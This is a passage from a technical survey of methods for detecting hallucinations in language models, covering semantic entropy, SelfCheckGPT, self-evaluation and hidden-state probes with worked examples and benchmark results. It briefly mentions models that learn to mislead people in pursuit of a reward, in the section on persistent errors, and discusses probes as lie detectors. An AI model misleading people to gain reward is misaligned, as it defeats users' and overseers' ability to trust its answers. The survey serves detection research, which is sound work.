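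Kuhn and colleagues used about 8,000 questions from each of two such sets. TriviaQA's quiz questions test a model's recall of facts, while CoQA has conversational questions about a supplied paragraph. The models' accuracy was 50.6 per cent on TriviaQA and 82.3 per cent on CoQA, which implies roughly 4,000 and 1,400 wrong answers respectively. Software marked an answer correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, a crude rule that can affect a detector's score. INSIDE and the *Nature* paper also used TriviaQA, along with Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

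None of these question sets was designed to measure hallucination, and the ten datasets that Burns and colleagues used weren't either. Those included film reviews to classify as positive or negative, news articles to sort by topic, and short stories to complete. Burns and colleagues had therefore shown that contrast-consistent search could separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary language tasks, but not that it could find hallucinations in a model's free text.

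Kuhn and colleagues say they chose question answering to test semantic entropy partly because answers are easier to check than summaries, which take more human work to grade. As a result, much of the early evidence for semantic entropy comes from short factual answers. A detector that does well on quiz questions might do much worse on a long summary, where one false detail can sit among many true ones.

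The imbalance lasted for years, and in 2026 Li and colleagues wrote that many studies still tested detectors on only a few tasks, typically factual questions or mathematics. OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets, including programming, tool use and questions in several languages. Only three of them (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and RAGTruth) come from benchmarks of truthfulness or hallucination. Most of the rest are ordinary tests of what models can do, such as TriviaQA, CoQA and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

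### What prompted later versions

A benchmark could still have prompted researchers to improve an existing method, but some later versions respond to weaknesses in the methods themselves. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) objects that Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding", and derives it from established measures of uncertainty for classifiers. Its tests again use free-form question answering.

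*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses a problem with contrast-consistent search, a method that compares the hidden states for a question answered "Yes" with those for the same question answered "No". The method first removes the most obvious difference, which comes from the words themselves, and then relies on the next most prominent difference being whether the answer is true. If that difference reflects something else, the method will find the wrong property. Better benchmark data would not remove this problem, because the method doesn't use labels to choose the property it finds.

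Complaints about existing evaluations have led more directly to new benchmarks. Ye and colleagues objected that public leaderboards ranked models by accuracy and ignored uncertainty. They used multiple-choice questions even for tasks such as summarisation, which normally require a model to write text, because random sampling makes the uncertainty of generated text hard to measure reproducibly. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet because researchers had tested detectors with different models, prompts and sampling settings, which made the published scores hard to compare.

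## How can the meanings of repeated answers reveal a hallucination?

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both assume that a model's repeated answers will agree in meaning when the model has learned a fact and vary when it hasn't. They can detect arbitrary errors, which are wrong answers that change from sample to sample, but they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### Perplexity, length-normalised entropy and self-evaluation

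Researchers usually compare these detectors with simpler scores. Perplexity requires the least computation because it needs only one answer and the probabilities of its tokens. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the average negative logarithm is 1.11 and the perplexity is about 3.0, roughly the same as if the model had chosen each token from three equally likely options.

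The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.41 and a 20-token answer 0.01. Length-normalised entropy removes this difference by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens, then averages the results over several sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this correction has little theoretical justification, since longer answers may really be more uncertain. In their tests, it had a large effect on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, and none on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or a short phrase.

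Self-evaluation means asking the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues proposed a version called P(True) in 2022. The model samples several answers, then receives a prompt that lists them, followed by the answer to check and the options "True" and "False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". The prompt usually also includes solved examples, so the method needs a few labelled answers.

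How well P(True) works seems to depend heavily on the model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested it on four sets of questions. Its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.47 for Llama-2-7B, slightly worse than guessing, but between 0.65 and 0.84 for a newer Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

### Why token probabilities mix wording with fact

Perplexity and length-normalised entropy both count uncertainty about wording as if it were uncertainty about fact. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of answers to a question about the capital of France. In the first, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the second, it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the answers, where p is each answer's probability, and is 0.94 in both cases. But in the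 second case the model has put 90 per cent of its probability on the right city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy reduces it to 0.33.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector, but one began "All the above", another repeated the whole list and a third began "These are all". Ordinary entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a probable error, but semantic entropy did not.

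### How to calculate semantic entropy

First, the model answers the same question several times, and only the random choice of tokens varies between runs. The software records each answer and, where available, its probability.

It then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model checks this using the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail that Paris is the capital of France.

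Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group. If it matches none of them, it starts a new group.

Next, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The sampled answers are only some of those the model could have given, so the totals rarely add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues divide each group's total by the sum over all groups, which gives a share P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_K for K groups. The semantic entropy is

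SE = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + … + P_K ln P_K).

The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. Suppose that three samples are "Paris", with a probability of 0.30, "It's Paris", with 0.10, and "Lyon", also with 0.10. The Paris group has 0.40 of the total of 0.50, so its share is 0.8 and Lyon's is 0.2. The semantic entropy is 0.50 nats. (Farquhar and colleagues also apply length normalisation to the probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

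If the token probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version counts the samples in each group. Two of the three samples mean Paris, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy. It needs only text, so it is a black-box method as long as a separate model does the grouping. In their tests, it did about as well as the full version.

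The following cases each have ten samples, all worded differently, and use the counting version:

| What the ten answers mean | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mean Paris | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six mean Paris, three Lyon and one Nice | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Each means a different city | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The entropy over wordings is always ln 10, or 2.30, because each of the ten distinct wordings has a share of 0.1. The semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean Paris, because they form one group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0. In the second case, the three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, giving a semantic entropy of 0.90.

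Kuhn and colleagues' original 2023 estimate took a plain average of −ln P over the groups, so a meaning that appeared once counted as much as one that appeared six times. For the shares in the second case, that formula gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. The *Nature* version weights each group by its share, as the definition of entropy requires.

The number of distinct meanings among the sampled answers can by itself help detect wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the samples had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Using this count as a detector gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the answers varied less, the count scored 0.66 and semantic entropy scored 0.77.

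### Results from the *Nature* paper

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google searches and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each set.

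Some of the questions came with a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left these passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The results therefore apply to answers from memory, not to how faithfully a model follows a supplied source.

For each question, the model wrote one answer to check at a temperature of 0.1, and ten more at a temperature of 1 for calculating the entropy. GPT-3.5 judged which of the ten meant the same thing. GPT-4 compared the answer being checked with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

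| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with larger models, which fits Ciosek and colleagues' later results, so its disadvantage may be smaller for current systems. Farquhar and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy when it declines to answer the questions with the highest scores, and semantic entropy again performed best.

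An AUROC of 0.79 was a clear improvement in 2024, but it leaves many errors undetected at any threshold that avoids frequent false alarms.

The figure covers every wrong answer, including persistent errors, which semantic entropy isn't designed to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the figure as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also argue that arbitrary errors must be common, because semantic entropy outperformed the probe even though a probe can also detect other kinds of error. This argument is weaker, since their probe was simple and trained on a few hundred examples, and a better probe might have done better than semantic entropy.

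### Applying semantic entropy to long texts

Two accurate biographies of the same person can present their claims in a different order, so resampling a whole paragraph would produce differences unrelated to errors. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their career.

Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by turning each claim into questions. A language model splits the text into separate claims and, for each one, writes six questions that it might answer. For the claim that someone was born in Leeds, one question might be "Where was this person born?" The original model then answers each question three times without seeing the claim. The software calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions. If more than half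 of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the software gives that question the maximum entropy.

They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The texts contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, so they used the counting version. It had a higher AUROC than either an adapted P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when they discarded the 20 per cent of claims with the worst scores, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

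This evidence is promising but limited to one model and 21 texts. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each claim requires 18 new answers, or 2,700 for the whole test. Farquhar and colleagues found that most of the method's mistakes came from the questions, which sometimes did not address the obvious point of a claim.

### How SelfCheckGPT differs

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, measures how well its 20 samples support a particular sentence of the original answer. It doesn't group the samples or calculate an entropy over their meanings.

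Semantic entropy scores the question, while SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer. Kang and colleagues use this distinction to classify uncertainty methods. If six of ten samples mean Paris, three Lyon and one Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever city the user was told. A SelfCheckGPT score based on the share of samples that fail to support the answer would be 0.4 for Paris, 0.7 for Lyon and 0.9 for Nice. This gives SelfCheckGPT an advantage when the answer being checked is unusual.

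Manakul and colleagues tested five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, for finding false sentences and for finding accurate ones in their GPT-3 articles. These figures cannot be compared with AUROC scores.

| Method | What it measures | False sentences | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
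| GPT-3's token probabilities, averaged | How improbable the sentence's tokens are | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | How improbable that token is | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| BERTScore version | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Question-answering version | Whether the samples give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about the sentence | 84.3 | 48.1 |
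| Single-word version | How rare the sentence's rarest token is in the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Entailment version | Whether each sample contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Prompt version | Whether ChatGPT finds that each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The versions that judge entailment or support did much better than those that compare words or surface similarity. The other three were worse at finding false sentences than a score based on GPT-3's least probable token. Repeated sampling seems to help most when the answers are compared by meaning, as in semantic entropy.

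In the prompt version, each "No" from ChatGPT counts as 1, each "Yes" as 0 and any other reply as 0.5, and the score is the average over the samples. A sample that leaves out a detail doesn't support it, so the omission counts against the sentence as much as a contradiction would. A true but minor detail could get a high score if few samples mention it.

The entailment version uses a smaller model that can classify a sample as entailing the sentence, contradicting it or neither. The score uses only the first two outcomes. If the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction are z_e and z_c, then the sample's contribution is

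exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

Manakul and colleagues suggest that this is the most practical version, because it comes close to the prompt version and needs less computation.

To test how much an outside source would help, they also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The prompt version's score for false sentences barely changed, at 93.6, but its score for accurate sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1, and its correlation with human ratings of whole articles rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A reliable source, when available, is therefore better than the model's own samples.

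Later researchers have also adapted the single-word version, which treats a synonym as a new and suspicious word. *SelfCheck-Eval* uses Word2Vec, an older system, to represent words as lists of numbers called vectors, then adds together the frequencies of words whose vectors have a similarity of at least 0.9. This still works one word at a time, so it can't recognise when two sentences state the same fact in different ways.

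### Reducing the cost

Semantic entropy with ten samples requires generating 11 answers when the user wanted one. Grouping the samples by meaning then requires comparing between nine pairs, if all ten mean the same thing, and 45 pairs, if all ten differ, with each pair checked in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues considered this extra computation small because they grouped the answers with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and one comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. The extra computation is less negligible when GPT-3.5 is the judge, as in the *Nature* tests.

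SelfCheckGPT's prompt version requires even more computation. Manakul and colleagues' articles had about eight sentences each, so checking one against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to ChatGPT, in addition to generating the samples.

The simplest remedy is to take fewer samples. With four samples instead of 20, the prompt version's correlation with human ratings of whole articles fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Using very few samples does more harm to semantic entropy. If two samples agree, the counting version gives an entropy of 0, although two matching answers are weak evidence that the model is certain.

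Ciosek and colleagues reduce this problem with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about how many different meanings a model's answers to a question usually have and updates it as samples arrive. The method also uses the fact that a meaning is at least as probable as its sampled wordings combined. If the two samples are "Paris" and "It's Paris", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the meaning Paris has a probability of at least 0.4. Up to 0.6 could still belong to other answers, so the estimated entropy stays above 0. If the first sample alone has a probability of 0.97, the entropy is almost certainly low and there is little need for a second sample.

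The method can also vary the number of samples by question. It samples until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. On average, it needed 41 per cent fewer samples than Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

Its advantage is greatest when there are few samples. Across 12 combinations of three models and four question sets, its AUROC with two samples averages 0.75, against 0.68 for the counting version. With five samples, the averages are 0.78 and 0.76. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with text alone. It also needs a training set for the prior, for which Ciosek and colleagues used 200 questions. Building this set is little work for a service that answers millions of similar questions, but it may not be worthwhile for a few unusual ones.

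In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) use a single answer instead of repeated ones. At each token, they calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for what could come next. They then compare the average and maximum of these entropies with reference values from correct answers. If the average is higher than 70 per cent of the reference values and the maximum is higher than 98 per cent, the score is the square root of 0.70 × 0.98, or 0.83.

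They tested the method on ten models and eight sets of questions, and report results statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several samples. The method is gray-box in the terms used here because it uses token probabilities, though they call it black-box. It also again mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about fact. If the result holds up, this mixing may do less harm than Kuhn and colleagues' argument suggests, at least when answers are short. However, failing to find a statistical difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, and comparisons under common protocols are a better test.

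Another way to save samples is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

### When the grouping goes wrong

Semantic entropy depends on judging correctly whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand and found that their grouping model was right 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA.

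The grouping rule itself causes some mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998, while another gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the rule put them in separate groups. The method therefore flagged the answer as a probable error even though the samples didn't disagree. Ordinary entropy usually performs worse, but it classified this answer correctly.

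For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the same group, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. If "1998" came first, both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" could join its group, because the software compares a new answer with only one member.

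Another solution is to measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes a score of this kind that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats the answers as points in a network and the similarity of each pair as the strength of the link between them. The score is calculated from the whole network and is roughly the number of distinct meanings, though it doesn't have to be a whole number. For two answers with similarity s, the score is 2/(1 + s), if each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. Unrelated answers score 2 and identical ones score 1. If the date and the year had a similarity of 0.8, they would score 1.11, so they would add only a little uncertainty.

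Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combine several scores, including semantic entropy and this one, because each does well on some models and datasets and poorly on others. They compare each score with its usual values on questions that the model answers correctly, and flag a question if at least one score is unusual enough. They report more consistent results than with any single score. Their labels probably favour this type of detector, though, because they count a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples are right. A question with 15 right answers and five varied wrong ones counts as a hallucination because of the same variation that the detectors measure.

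Even perfect grouping can't help if a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a city in France could give ten different correct answers and get the highest possible score for ten samples.

### Why ten identical wrong answers score 0

If a model gives Lyon as the capital of France in all ten samples, the answers form one group with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten answers of Paris would also score 0. The calculation doesn't use the real capital, so it can only measure whether the answers agree.

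Taking more samples doesn't help, because 100 identical answers also score 0. SelfCheckGPT has the same problem, since every sample would support the false sentence. Both methods can also miss an error that the model makes most, but not all, of the time. If the model answers Lyon 95 per cent of the time, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten samples will be Lyon.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They exclude errors that a model has learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model has learned to mislead people in pursuit of a reward. They consider these different problems that need different solutions.

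How much this matters depends on how common persistent errors are. Suppose every right answer scores 0, 30 per cent of the wrong answers are persistent and also score 0, and all the other wrong answers score higher. Each persistent error ties with every right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, even though the detector catches every arbitrary error with no false alarms.

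## How can a model's hidden states reveal a hallucination?

Semantic entropy gives a score of 0 to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. A probe might still catch that answer, because it checks the hidden states behind a single answer for signs of error and doesn't rely on comparing answers. Probes also take much less compute than repeated sampling. Their main weakness is that a probe trained on one kind of question or text often does much worse on another.

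### Training a probe on true and false statements

SAPLMA shows the usual steps. Azaria and Mitchell fed each of their 6,084 true and false statements to a language model and recorded the hidden state for the statement's last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole statement.

It was less clear which layer to read. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the final layer mostly predicts the next token, while early layers process simpler features of the text. They therefore trained separate classifiers on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B.

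Azaria and Mitchell knew which statements were true for five of the six topics, because they had made the false ones by swapping values in a table. ChatGPT wrote the statements for the sixth topic, general science. Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that at least one checker questioned.

The classifier is a small neural network. It takes the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and produces one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. It has about 1.1 million adjustable weights but was trained on only about 5,000 statements, so it might have memorised them. To check, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels and trained it again. Its accuracy on the training data was 62.5 per cent with shuffled labels and 86.4 per cent with the real ones, so it must have been using some pattern in the hidden states.

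They tested each classifier on a topic it had not seen in training. The one tested on cities, for example, was trained on statements about animals, companies, inventions, chemical elements and science. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B, at layer 20, and 83 per cent for Llama-2-7B, at layer 16. These figures slightly overstate accuracy because they come from the layer that did best on the test statements. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 92 per cent on cities.

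When Azaria and Mitchell instead asked OPT-6.7B whether the statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy averaged only 54 per cent. The probability the model assigned to a sentence was not a good guide to its truth either. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", probably because the first is shorter and more common. SAPLMA scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

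The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. On 245 of these, the probe reached 64 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76 at its best layer. Part of the problem was the threshold, since the probe classified about 70 per cent of the sentences as true when only about half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71 per cent. GPT-4 labelled the 245 sentences with 84 per cent accuracy from the text alone. The best layer for these sentences was 28 instead of 20, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain.

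### Training without correctness labels

People have to check thousands of answers to train a probe on natural errors, and a new model may need a new set of checked answers. Contrast-consistent search, HaloScope and MIND each replace the human labels with something that takes less work to produce.

Contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. Burns and colleagues take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feed the model two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". They record the last token's hidden state for each version. From each "Yes" state they subtract the average of all the "Yes" states, and they do the same for "No", so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups. The probe then turns each state into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training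 makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the total is 0.25. To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the first case, so the answer is "Yes".

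A probe that swapped true and false on every question could also reduce the total to 0. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which requires knowing the right answers. They also described a way to choose without labels, but did not use it for their main results.

Over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with a prompt full of wrong answers. The prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80 to 71 per cent, while contrast-consistent search stayed above 82 per cent. This is the best evidence in their study that hidden states can be more reliable than what a model writes, but it comes mainly from UnifiedQA, because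 the prompt didn't mislead most of the other models.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start with answers that a model has already given and that nobody has labelled. They record the last token's hidden state for each question and answer, subtract the average, and use a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Each answer then gets the score

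(σ₁⟨f, v₁⟩² + … + σ_k⟨f, v_k⟩²)/k,

where f is the answer's hidden state after the subtraction, v₁ to v_k are the k main directions, ⟨f, v₁⟩ is how far f extends along the first of them, and σ₁ reflects how much all the answers vary in that direction. With one direction and σ₁ = 1, answers at 0.5, −0.3 and 4 would score 0.25, 0.09 and 16. HaloScope would treat the third as a probable hallucination. It assumes that most answers are right and lie near the average, while hallucinated ones lie further out. Answers above a threshold become the "hallucinated" examples for training a classifier, and the rest become the "truthful" ones.

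On TruthfulQA, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, close to the 0.810 of a classifier trained on real labels. Du and colleagues still used 100 validation questions with reference answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold, and they had only about 500 unlabelled questions for training. The method could go wrong if answers vary most in something unrelated to truth, such as topic.

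Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, create labels automatically from Wikipedia for a probe called MIND. They cut an article off just before a randomly chosen name and have the model continue. If the continuation starts with the missing name, they label it correct. If the name appears nowhere in the model's sentence, they label it hallucinated. For example, if an article reads "She moved to Vienna" and the model continues "She moved to" with "Berlin", the rule rightly labels the continuation hallucinated. But it would also label "Austria's capital" hallucinated, even though Vienna is Austria's capital.

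Su and colleagues argue that a probe should learn from text the model has written itself. They compared their probe, MIND, with SAPLMA on passages written by six models, which people had labelled sentence by sentence. The correlation with these labels was between 0.43 and 0.52 for MIND's scores and between −0.14 and 0.05 for SAPLMA's. They attribute SAPLMA's poor results to its training statements, which the model had not written. However, the comparison favours MIND, because its training text and the test passages were both continuations of Wikipedia articles.

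Li and colleagues considered MIND's labels too closely tied to Wikipedia for the varied tasks in OpenHalDet, so they trained MIND's classifier on labelled answers instead. Its OpenHalDet scores therefore measure the performance of an ordinary supervised probe.

### EigenScore

*INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, a detector that needs no training but requires several answers to the same question. Like semantic entropy, it measures how much the answers differ, but it compares their hidden states instead of using a second model to check whether they mean the same thing.

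The software samples K answers and takes one vector from the hidden states of each. It then calculates a covariance matrix Σ, a table with K rows and K columns that records how closely each pair of vectors varies together. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI),

where det is the determinant, I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α is a small constant called a regulariser. The determinant is close to 0 when some of the vectors are nearly the same and larger when they point in different directions.

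Suppose there are two answers and the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and r elsewhere. Without α, the determinant is 1 − r², so the EigenScore is half the natural logarithm of 1 − r². The score is −1.96 for very similar answers with an r of 0.99, and −0.02 for different answers with an r of 0.2. Answers that differ therefore get a higher score, which indicates a greater risk of hallucination. If the answers are identical, r is 1 and the determinant is 0, which has no logarithm. Adding an α of 0.001 solves this and gives a score of about −3.1.

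Semantic entropy sorts answers into strict groups, so it can treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. EigenScore avoids this by comparing the answers as vectors, which can be partly alike. But it still misses errors that the model repeats consistently, because identical answers get the lowest possible score even when they are wrong.

Comparing hidden states does not seem to detect hallucinations much more accurately than semantic entropy does. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. EigenScore's average AUROC was within 0.004 of semantic entropy's on each of three models. They also propose a score that is easier to interpret, the effective number of different directions among the hidden-state vectors.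 Two identical vectors score 1, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length score 2. This score's average AUROC was less than 0.006 higher than EigenScore's.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use sampling only to train the detector. They sample many answers from the model for each training question and calculate their semantic entropy. They then train a probe to predict this value from the hidden states behind a single answer, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong.

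With ten samples per question, 1,000 training questions would require 10,000 sampled answers. Checking another 100,000 questions by sampling would require a million more, while the probe would need only the answer each user asked for.

Running a probe takes very little time. Su and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat took an average of 1.52 seconds to write a response, and the MIND probe took 0.05 seconds to check it. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT took 15.3 seconds, ten times as long as writing the response.

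*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic entropy probes as competitive with sampling but less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is expected because the probe only estimates what sampling measures directly. A semantic entropy probe also learns to give low scores to persistent errors, because their semantic entropy is 0. A probe trained on correctness might learn to flag them. However, Kossen and colleagues report that their semantic entropy probes worked better on unfamiliar datasets than probes trained on correctness.

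### Finding the error inside an answer

A probe that reads only the last token can miss a signal that appears earlier. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in particular tokens, especially those that state the answer. If a model writes "The capital of France is Lyon, a large city on the Rhône", a probe should read the hidden state at "Lyon" rather than at the end of the sentence.

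Obeso and colleagues use hidden states to score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. They look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because entities have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

To get training data, Obeso and colleagues had models write detailed answers to thousands of questions about subjects such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person could be wrongly labelled a hallucination.

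The basic probe is linear: it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's hidden state and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. It reads a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of the entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error might be in the last two digits. If the tokens scored 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the whole phrase would score 0.9. Training gradually shifts the emphasis from individual tokens to this highest score, so the probe can give "born in" low scores even when the year is wrong.

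The table gives the results on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 |
| Probe with small trainable additions to the model | 0.90 |

The additions in the last row, called low-rank adapters, slightly change the model, so they can affect what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this effect by penalising changes to the model's predictions during training. The linear probe does not change the model and is almost as accurate.

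These results are much better than semantic entropy's, but the probe had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of labels used to grade it. Those labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, Claude found 81 per cent of the errors and also flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities. The probe may have learned some of Claude's mistakes, which would raise its score when it is graded against Claude's labels.

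As a demonstration, Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and abstain when the probe's score was high, which made the answers it did give more reliable. Semantic entropy can't easily do this, because it needs several complete answers before it can produce a score.

### Does a probe read truth?

A probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones in its training data, which may be something other than truth. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, but it also resembles sentences that appear many times in a language model's training text. A probe that detected only familiarity would do well on such examples, but it could classify a popular misconception as true and an unusual fact as false.

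Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) make this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search and found that both could fail when the statements contained a simple negation. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should classify "The atomic number of Hydrogen is not 34" as true. They also argue that there are conceptual reasons to expect such methods to fail, even if language models have something like beliefs.

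Contrast-consistent search shows the conceptual problem most clearly. Its formula rewards any property that one answer has and the opposite answer lacks. Truth is such a property, but so is agreement with what most people believe, and nothing in the formula favours truth. The two differ on the kind of misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on unseen topics, which answers only part of the objection. The test shows that SAPLMA learned more than facts about particular topics, but a probe that detected only how familiar a sentence was would also carry over from animals to cities. Their examples give mixed evidence. SAPLMA gave a low score to "The Earth is flat", although the phrase is common. But it also gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", apparently because "basketeer" is a rare word, though they count the sentence as true. They suspected that the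 probe classified any plausible-sounding sentence as true.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) uses two directions in the hidden states instead of one, and argues that this explains why earlier probes failed on negated statements. The method handles negation well, but it doesn't show that the two directions track truth rather than, for example, agreement with the training text.

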